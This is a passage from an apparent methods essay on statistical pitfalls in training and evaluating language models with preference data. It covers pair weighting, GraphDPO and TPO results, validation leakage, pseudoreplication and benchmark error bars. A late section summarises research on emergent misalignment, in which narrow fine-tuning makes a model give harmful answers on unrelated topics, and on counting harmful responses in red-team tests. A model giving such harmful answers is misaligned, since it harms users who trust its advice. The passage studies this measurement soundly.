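A developer who already has many pairs per prompt can keep them all and weight each by 1/m, where m is the number of pairs from its prompt, as the InstructGPT loss does. This adds almost no computation and discards no labels, but a prompt whose only pair is mislabelled then has as much influence as a prompt with 28 pairs.

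Weighting also changes what the model learns. Suppose half the prompts are hard and half are easy. Each hard prompt has four right answers out of eight, which gives 16 usable pairs, and each easy prompt has seven right answers out of eight, which gives 7. The longer response wins 60% of the pairs from hard prompts and 35% of those from easy prompts. Across all the pairs, it wins 52.4%, so a reward model that could see only length would learn to prefer longer responses. If every prompt has equal weight, the figure is 47.5%, and the model would learn to prefer shorter ones.

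Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would not resolve this disagreement. A model that can distinguish hard prompts from easy ones could learn both preferences, and the weights would then matter less. Otherwise, the developer should choose weights that reflect the prompts users will send. Weighting each prompt by its number of usable pairs is a poor substitute, because that number depends on how evenly the eight responses happened to split between right and wrong.

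Keeping one pair per prompt removes the repetition, but in the running example it would discard 27,000 labels. The results also depend on which pair is kept. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports experiments that used DPO to train models on one pair per prompt, chosen from between 5 and 200 responses. When the pair consisted of the best and worst responses, generating more responses eventually stopped helping or made the trained model worse. Replacing the worst response with one about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward worked better, and the model kept improving as the number of responses grew.

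If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five responses is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. Always rejecting the worst response therefore produces more extreme rejections as more responses are sampled. Both rules need a good reward model to score the responses, and generating 200 responses to use two of them takes a lot of compute.

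A loss over the whole group uses all the responses without treating each pair as a separate example. In *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), this loss is called GraphDPO. It sorts the responses to a prompt into classes with equal scores, and links each response to every response in a lower class. Writing sᵢ for the implicit reward of response i, each response that beats at least one other contributes

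−log( exp(sᵢ) / ( exp(sᵢ) + Σ exp(sₖ) ) ),

where the sum runs over all the responses that it beats. The fraction is the Plackett-Luce probability of picking response i from a set made up of itself and everything worse. GraphDPO averages these terms within each prompt and then averages the results over prompts. With three right answers and five wrong ones, 15 pairs become three terms. Two right answers have no link between them, so the loss doesn't force the model to prefer one. If there are only two responses and one is better, the loss is identical to DPO's.

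The software can compute the sum for each class once and reuse it, so the computation needed for the loss grows with the number of responses instead of the number of pairs. This saving is small compared with the computation needed to run the language model, which has to process all eight responses, whereas DPO on one pair processes two.

Prompts don't have exactly equal influence in GraphDPO, even with averaging within each prompt. If a prompt has w wrong answers and the rest are right, the total push toward the right answers at the start of training is proportional to w/(w + 1). This fraction is 7/8 if one of eight answers is right, and 1/2 if seven are. DPO on all the pairs, averaged within each prompt, would give 1/2 in both cases. GraphDPO therefore gives harder prompts more weight, which may be useful but is another change in what the model is trained to do.

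Liu and colleagues report that a model trained with GraphDPO solved 92.4% of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.1% for a model trained with DPO. Both methods generated eight responses per prompt, but DPO trained only on the best and worst. The experiment doesn't compare GraphDPO with DPO on all the available pairs, so it can't show how much a graph loss helps with correlation.

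GraphDPO scored 88.8% with two responses per prompt, 92.0% with four and 92.4% with eight, so most of the gain came from going from two to four. The two-response version has the same preference loss as DPO, yet it scored higher than the DPO baseline, whose pairs were chosen from eight responses. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from how the baseline's pairs were chosen, or from some other difference in training.

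### Validation pairs that resemble the training data

Developers use held-out pairs to decide when to stop training and which model to keep. In the running example, a developer might hold out a random 10% of the 28,000 pairs. Each response belongs to seven pairs, and if one of them is held out, the chance that the other six are too is about one in a million. Practically every response in the validation set therefore also occurs in training, along with its prompt, and only the pairings are new.

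Often even the label of a validation pair can be deduced from the training labels. If the labels come from a ranking, and response A beats C and C beats B in the training data, then A must beat B. With 10% of the pairs held out for validation, about 70% of the validation labels can be deduced this way. A model that memorised the training labels, and guessed when they didn't determine the answer, would get about 85% of the validation pairs right, but only 50% of pairs from new prompts.

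Splitting by prompt prevents this leakage. Holding out 100 prompts with all their pairs gives the same 2,800 validation pairs, but none of their prompts or responses occur in training. However, accuracy measured on only 100 prompts isn't very precise. At 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the 2,800 pairs were independent. Grouped cross-validation makes the estimate more precise by dividing the prompts into, say, ten parts and holding out each in turn. Every prompt is then used for validation, but the developer has to train ten models.

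For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues went further and split the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training set and the validation or test sets. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. This may be why they noticed the overfitting. If they had split the comparisons at random, a reward model that memorised responses could have looked better on the validation set while getting worse on new prompts.

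How much grouping matters depends on the data. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) compared grouped cross-validation with random splits on simulated clustered data, using linear models and random forests (which average many decision trees). When all the input features varied within clusters, random splits underestimated the error only slightly with 10 clusters, and the two methods showed no notable difference with 50. When one feature was the same for every observation in a cluster, random splits often underestimated the error considerably, although less so with 50 clusters.

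Earlier studies that Hornung and colleagues review found larger effects, probably because their clusters were few and large or each contained only one label. Preference data resemble the less favourable simulation in one respect, because all pairs from a prompt share its text. But preference datasets usually have thousands of prompts, and anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of the reward margin. However, a large language model can memorise far more than a linear model. The simulations therefore show that leakage can matter, but they don't reliably estimate how much it matters for reward models.

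Ouyang and colleagues measured how well reward models generalise to new labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers in the held-out group with 69.6%. A validation set containing only familiar labellers would have overstated accuracy for new ones by about three percentage points.

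Hornung and colleagues do recommend a random split if the model will make predictions for new observations from the same clusters, as when a developer wants a reward model to rank new responses to the training prompts. Even then, the developer should hold out responses instead of pairs. In the running example, the developer could set aside two of the eight responses to each prompt, test on the pair they form, and train on the 15 pairs among the other six. If the reward model also has to judge unfamiliar openings, the developer should leave all four completions of one first half out of training. Otherwise the model could learn from siblings of the test responses how their shared opening tends to turn out.

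Leakage can affect which model is chosen as well as how models score. Hornung and colleagues cite a study in which the ranking of several learning methods depended on whether the test data came from the training clusters or from new ones. A method that memorises prompts better than another could outscore it on a random split of the pairs but score lower on a split by prompt.

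## When a paper claims that one method beats another

A researcher who recommends a training method is making a claim about models that nobody has trained yet. Anyone who follows the advice will use different random seeds, and probably different preference data, a different base model and different prompts. The method's advantage can change with each of these.

### What a repeated experiment can vary

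A researcher who compares two methods can repeat the experiment while varying any of five things: the answers sampled from a trained model, the test questions, the training seed, the generated preference data, and the base model. Repeating the experiment measures only the variation that comes from the things that were changed.

In a hypothetical comparison of two methods, a researcher uses one base model, one generated dataset and one training run per method, and 5,000 test questions. The measured difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across regenerated datasets, 0.5 points across training seeds, 0.4 points across sets of test questions and 0.3 points across fresh answers to the same questions. If these sources are independent, their variances add, so the standard error is √(0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09), or 0.93 points. The researcher then repeats the experiment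 20 times, averages the 20 differences, and computes a standard error from their scatter.

| What changes between repeats | Claim that the scatter supports | Standard error from the scatter | True standard error for new data and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | These two models differ on these questions | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Answers and training seeds | The methods differ with this dataset, on these questions | 0.13 | 0.73 |
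| Answers, seeds and preference data | The methods differ with data made this way, on these questions | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Answers, seeds, preference data and test questions | The methods differ with data made this way, on questions of this kind | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If only the answers change, the error bar is about 13 times too small for a claim about the methods. This is simple pseudoreplication, like counting more beetles in the same two halves of a field.

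A claim about base models in general needs evidence from several base models, and each counts as one observation, however many runs it gets. Test questions are easier to handle because the differences between questions within one benchmark already show, without new benchmarks, how much the choice of questions matters.

### Error bars for test questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a large imaginary population of similar questions. A model's score on a question is its average score on that question, x, plus the luck of the particular answer, which has variance σ². If the model answers each of n questions K times, and the researcher averages the K scores before doing anything else, the variance of the benchmark score is

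( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n.

Extra answers per question shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

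Some benchmarks also contain groups of related questions. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller obtained a standard error of 0.86 points by treating the 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points by clustering them by problem. With ten questions per cluster, the increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on the same problem. For DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

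When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. This is blocking, with the question as the block. In Miller's example, a fictional model called Galleon beats another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics problems, but trails it by 3.1 points on the 164 coding problems of HumanEval and by 2.7 points on MGSM. The paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively, so only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks.

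These methods need a table that lists the results for each question. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that analyses such tables by running paired tests, resampling whole clusters, and correcting for the number of comparisons. One of its paired tests, McNemar's, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Chandrahas used the library to reanalyse published scores for nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, would each be significant without the correction, with p-values between 0.017 and 0.029. The analysis was unpaired because only the overall scores were public. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a paired analysis would probably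 have found more gaps significant.

Both papers treat the trained models as fixed, so their standard errors don't measure how much the gap would vary if a researcher trained the models again.

### Twenty experiments on one part of TPO

Liao and colleagues tested the significance of the adaptive step reward, a component of Tree Preference Optimization (TPO) that reweights the steps of two responses when computing their reward margin. They ran 20 "independent experiments" with the component and 20 without it, and compared the averages with a t-test. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with standard errors across the 20 experiments.

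| Benchmark | With adaptive step reward | Without | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.54 ± 0.06 | 55.18 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.0004 |
| SVAMP | 48.00 ± 0.06 | 47.80 ± 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| ASDiv | 59.25 ± 0.11 | 58.60 ± 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.0013 |
| GSM-Plus | 54.86 ± 0.04 | 54.33 ± 0.05 | 0.53 | below 0.00001 |

For a second model, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, the gains were 0.30 to 0.53 points, with p-values below 0.02. All eight results remain significant at the 5% level after the correction for multiple tests that Chandrahas used.

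The p-value for MATH means that if the component made no difference to the average score, two sets of 20 experiments would differ by at least this much only about once in 2,500 attempts. That is strong evidence of a real difference on these questions. But what the difference means depends on what varied between experiments, and Liao and colleagues say only that the conditions were identical.

If every experiment used a newly trained model, the test involved 80 training runs across the two base models, and it supports a claim about the method on this dataset. If one model was trained per version and evaluated 20 times, the test shows only that two particular models differ. Either way, the test probably doesn't account for how results would vary with new preference data, since the paper describes generating just one dataset.

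The size of the scatter doesn't settle the question. A standard error of 0.06 across 20 experiments corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.27 points, or fewer than three questions in 1,000. If the model had sampled fresh answers each time, with its chance of success spread evenly as in Miller's example, the standard deviation on 1,000 questions would have been about 1.3 points. So the answers changed very little from one experiment to the next, which could happen with retrained models that always choose the most probable token or with one model sampled at a very low temperature.

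The standard errors of 0.06 and 0.07 also omit the variation that comes from the choice of test questions. The untrained base models' scores are multiples of 0.02 on MATH and 0.1 on SVAMP, which fits benchmarks of 5,000 and 1,000 questions. At those sizes, the choice of questions alone gives a single score a standard error of about 0.7 points on MATH and 1.6 points on SVAMP, much larger than the gains of 0.36 and 0.20.

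That comparison is too harsh, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. A gain of 0.36 points on MATH is a net gain of 18 questions out of 5,000. Suppose every question whose result changed went from always wrong to always right, or the reverse. If 50 questions changed, 34 for the better and 16 for the worse, the standard error of the gain would be √50/5,000, or 0.14 points, and the gain would be clearly significant. If 200 changed, 109 for the better and 91 for the worse, the standard error would be 0.28 points, and the gain would not be significant. A net gain of 18 is significant only if no more than about 84 questions changed.

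On SVAMP the net gain is two questions. Even if those were the only two that changed, the result would be no more surprising than getting two heads in two coin tosses. Small improvements spread over many questions could still be significant, but checking this requires the results for individual questions, and Liao and colleagues published only averages.

The benchmark averages give some indirect evidence about performance on other questions. The four gains for Qwen2-7B-Instruct lie between 0.20 and 0.65 points, and gains this similar would be unlikely if the choice of questions had added an error of a point or more to each. Treating each benchmark as one observation gives a mean gain of 0.44 points with a standard error of 0.10 (p ≈ 0.02). The adaptive step reward therefore probably helped the tested models a little on other mathematics problems too, but how far this extends to models trained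 on other preference data is much less certain.

### More data or a better method

The gap between TPO and DPO is much larger. Liao and colleagues compared them on five base models and four mathematics benchmarks, and TPO scored higher in all 20 combinations. Its lead, averaged over the benchmarks, ranged from 1.4 to 4.2 points across the base models. Counting each base model once, the mean lead is 3.2 points (95% interval 1.7 to 4.6). Five models are a small sample, and two of them are Qwen2 models of different sizes, but the lead is clearly not limited to one base model.

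This result doesn't show that TPO's loss function is better, because TPO learned from all ten solutions to each problem, while ordinary DPO learned from a pair. Liao and colleagues addressed this by adding two baselines that apply DPO to nine pairs from each ranked list of ten.

| Training | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 50.89 | 71.92 |
| DPO, each solution paired with the next in the ranking | 51.63 | 72.11 |
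| DPO, the best solution paired with each of the others | 53.27 | 72.68 |
| TPO, whole ranked list | 54.43 | 73.36 |

For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, pairing the best solution with each of the others recovers 2.38 points of TPO's 3.54-point lead, or about two thirds. For DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, it recovers about half. TPO's loss can account for at most the remaining 1.16 points for Qwen2 and 0.68 points for DeepSeekMath.

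But the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation either. Pairing each solution with the next one in the ranking also gives nine pairs per problem, yet it recovers only a fifth of the lead for Qwen2 and an eighth for DeepSeekMath. The choice of pairs seems to matter more than their number. In the best-against-the-rest dataset, every pair pushes the model toward the best solution, whereas most of the pushes cancel at the start of training when only neighbours are paired. The nine-pair datasets also involve more training, since one pass takes nine times as many updates at the same batch size.

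Best-against-the-rest DPO on Qwen2-7B-Instruct has exactly the same scores on all four benchmarks as those Liao and colleagues report for a version of TPO with a simpler pairwise loss. For DeepSeekMath, three of the four scores match and the other differs by 0.1 points. The two labels probably refer to the same experiment. If so, it may have used all 45 pairs per problem instead of nine, or included the adaptive step reward, which would make the effects of the data and the method harder to separate.

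Poor tuning of the baseline is a less likely explanation for the lead. Liao and colleagues tried three values of β, the setting that controls drift from the reference model. DPO's best average was 51.78, and TPO averaged 55.14 at the same β, so the gap hardly changed.

A cleaner test of a loss function would give both methods the same responses, labels and amount of tuning, and report the number of updates. Kim and colleagues similarly matched their datasets when comparing tree search with independent sampling. Without such matching, repeated runs only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of a new loss and more data.

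### Regenerating the preference data

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, repeated the whole process of making the data. They wanted to know which pairs a developer should pay people to label, given that generating another response costs much less than a human judgment. They prove upper and lower limits on how far a DPO model falls short of the best possible one after n labelled comparisons. Both limits are proportional to

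tr( I Σ⁻¹ ) / n,

where tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). The matrix Σ describes how the reward margins of the selected pairs respond to changes in the model's parameters, and I describes how much each change in the parameters alters the model's behaviour. A good selection contains pairs that are informative about the parameters that matter most. Pairs of nearly identical responses add little to Σ, and if a prompt's responses are all nearly identical, Han and colleagues note that some parameters can't be learned however many comparisons people make. This could be a problem for siblings that branch late.

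They tested the approach by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. In one experiment they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The baseline always used the first two responses. They ran this experiment 80 times and a related one on selecting prompts 30 times, each time drawing new prompts, generating new responses, selecting pairs again and retraining the model. Their selection rule gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and drift from the reference model.

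The error bars in these experiments include variation from the prompts, the responses, the selection and the training, so they support a claim about the selection rule rather than about one lucky dataset. They don't include variation between base models, since every run started from the same one. Han and colleagues were similarly careful in a simulation with five artificial problems, each repeated 20 times. They computed the standard error from the five problems, not from the 100 repetitions.

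Their largest experiment is less well replicated. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs selected from 160,800 human comparisons, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers to 500 test prompts. They don't mention repeating the training run. With 500 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Han and colleagues report that their method won at three sampling temperatures and at several dataset sizes. These results are less independent than they appear. The tests at all three temperatures use the same trained models and the same test prompts. The baseline takes the first pairs in the pool, so its 96,480-pair dataset contains every pair in its 80,400-pair dataset.

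### Many answers to few prompts

Safety evaluations often collect many answers to each prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as reckless medical tips, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The main tests use 83 prompts. The model answers eight standard questions 50 times each and the other 75 prompts four times each, for a total of 700 answers per training run and 2,100 over three runs.

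Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%. The eight standard questions supply 57% of the answers, so pooling would also have given those questions most of the weight.

One intervention removed a small set of directions from the model's internal activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell to zero on all 83 prompts, whereas removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. No reasonable choice of unit of analysis would overturn a difference this large, at least for this model and these prompts. Nadaf points out, however, that the control used only one random set, so its interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between random sets.

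For a weaker intervention, the unit of analysis does affect the conclusion. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along certain directions, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for misaligned continuations over aligned ones. Counting each test item separately gave a reduction of 0.541 with p = 0.033. Counting each prompt once gave a larger reduction, 0.647, but p = 0.052. Nadaf rightly reports both. The two p-values represent nearly the same strength of evidence, but a reader who saw only the smaller one would have been a little too confident.

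The misalignment rate itself fell from 22.6% to 20.9% under this intervention, with about 700 answers in each group. Nadaf reads this as confirming the direction of the effect, but the difference would be less than one standard error even if all the answers were independent, so it is very weak evidence for that direction.

The study also illustrates the benefit of pairing. Nadaf compared how the first step of training on insecure code changes the model's preferences when the prompt presents the code as educational and when it doesn't. The two effects had a correlation of 0.99 across 75 prompts and differed by only about 7% of their size, but the paired difference was clearly significant. With that correlation and equal variances, an unpaired analysis would have had a standard error about ten times as large and would have missed the difference.

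A published result can also leave unclear whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 describes a test with 328 harmful prompts. In four cases, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, so there were 1,640 responses.

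Four prompts out of 328 gives an estimate of 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response in five attempts. Users receive single responses, and Kaur points out that the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures. Dividing 4 by the 1,640 responses would mix a count of prompts with a count of responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total.

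Counting units is even harder when a human expert attacks the model and adapts each attempt to the model's last response. Kaur argues that 100 such attempts count as one trial because they are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires starting again, either with another expert or without any memory of the first attack.

Rare failures also make it hard to compare two training methods. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,679 independent prompts for each model. The widely used AdvBench benchmark has 520, which gives a power of 23%. If those prompts come in families of ten similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9, and the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

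### When less replication is enough

Sometimes only performance on the benchmark itself matters, as when a contest gives a prize for the highest score on a fixed set of questions, or a company tests its assistant on every command it supports. In such cases, the small standard errors in TPO's significance test don't need to be widened to account for other questions, but the test then supports conclusions only about that benchmark.

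Large effects also remain significant under a stricter analysis. On SVAMP, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 33.9 before any preference training and 48.2 after TPO. This gain is 6.5 standard errors even in an unpaired test, and clustering would have to multiply the variance by 11 to make it insignificant. TPO's lead over ordinary DPO on the same benchmark is 3.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors in an unpaired test. A reader can therefore accept that training helped without seeing the results for each question, but needs those results to judge whether TPO beats DPO on SVAMP-like problems.

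The most serious objection to retraining is the compute it requires, though this is often manageable for small models. The GPT-2 runs by Han and colleagues took between a few minutes and an hour each. Their 2.8-billion-parameter runs took about an hour on four GPUs, so training two methods on five datasets each would take around 40 GPU-hours, not counting the time to generate and label the data.

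A few runs can be enough if the gap is large. If runs of each method vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three runs per method can establish a gap of about 1.1 points at the 5% level, and ten runs a gap of about 0.5. A researcher who can do five runs should usually regenerate the preference data for each one. In the hypothetical comparison at the start of this section, the standard error for new data and questions would be 0.77 points with five runs on one dataset and 0.55 with one run on each of five datasets. But the researcher then can't tell how much of the variation comes from the data and how much from the training.

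None of this is realistic for the largest models. Developers can repeat the experiment on a smaller model to get an idea of the variation, although it may differ at full size. They can also make a narrower claim, such as "This model scored higher than that one on new questions." That requires only one run of each method, and it is often all a user of the model wants to know.

### How common the error is

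The papers discussed here are not a random sample, so they can't show how often researchers use the wrong unit. There is some evidence about related habits. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the nine described the correlation between trials. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey of language processing papers, in which Dror and colleagues found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests.

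Neither review counts how often alignment researchers compute error bars with the wrong n by treating correlated pairs or repeated answers as independent, which is a different mistake from leaving error bars out. Surveys of pseudoreplication in ecology and animal research can't supply an estimate, because their rates varied widely and retraining a language model costs far more than adding a plot or a litter. The frequency of the error in alignment research is therefore uncertain, and incomplete reporting would make it hard to measure. For instance, a reviewer couldn't tell from the TPO paper whether its 20 experiments used the right unit of analysis.

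### What to report

Researchers already have most of the missing information, so they can publish it without collecting anything new. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and clusters beside each score, along with paired differences and their standard errors. Kaur asks for the trial unit, the exact counts and the number of responses per prompt. The table adds the layers that matter for claims about a training method, with an invented example.

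| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A beats method B on new school mathematics problems, for this base model |
| Preference data | 1,000 prompts, 8,000 responses and 28,000 pairs per dataset |
| Repetitions | Five datasets per method, one training run on each |
| What changed between repetitions | Prompts, responses, labels and training seed |
| What the methods shared | Responses, labels, number of updates and effort spent on tuning |
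| Test set | 5,000 questions, with no shared passages or templates |
| Answers per question | Four, averaged before the analysis |
| Difference between methods | 1.2 points |
| Standard error across datasets | 0.4 points |
| Standard error across questions, paired | 0.3 points |
| Number of comparisons made | Three, all reported |
| Results for each question and run | Published with the paper |
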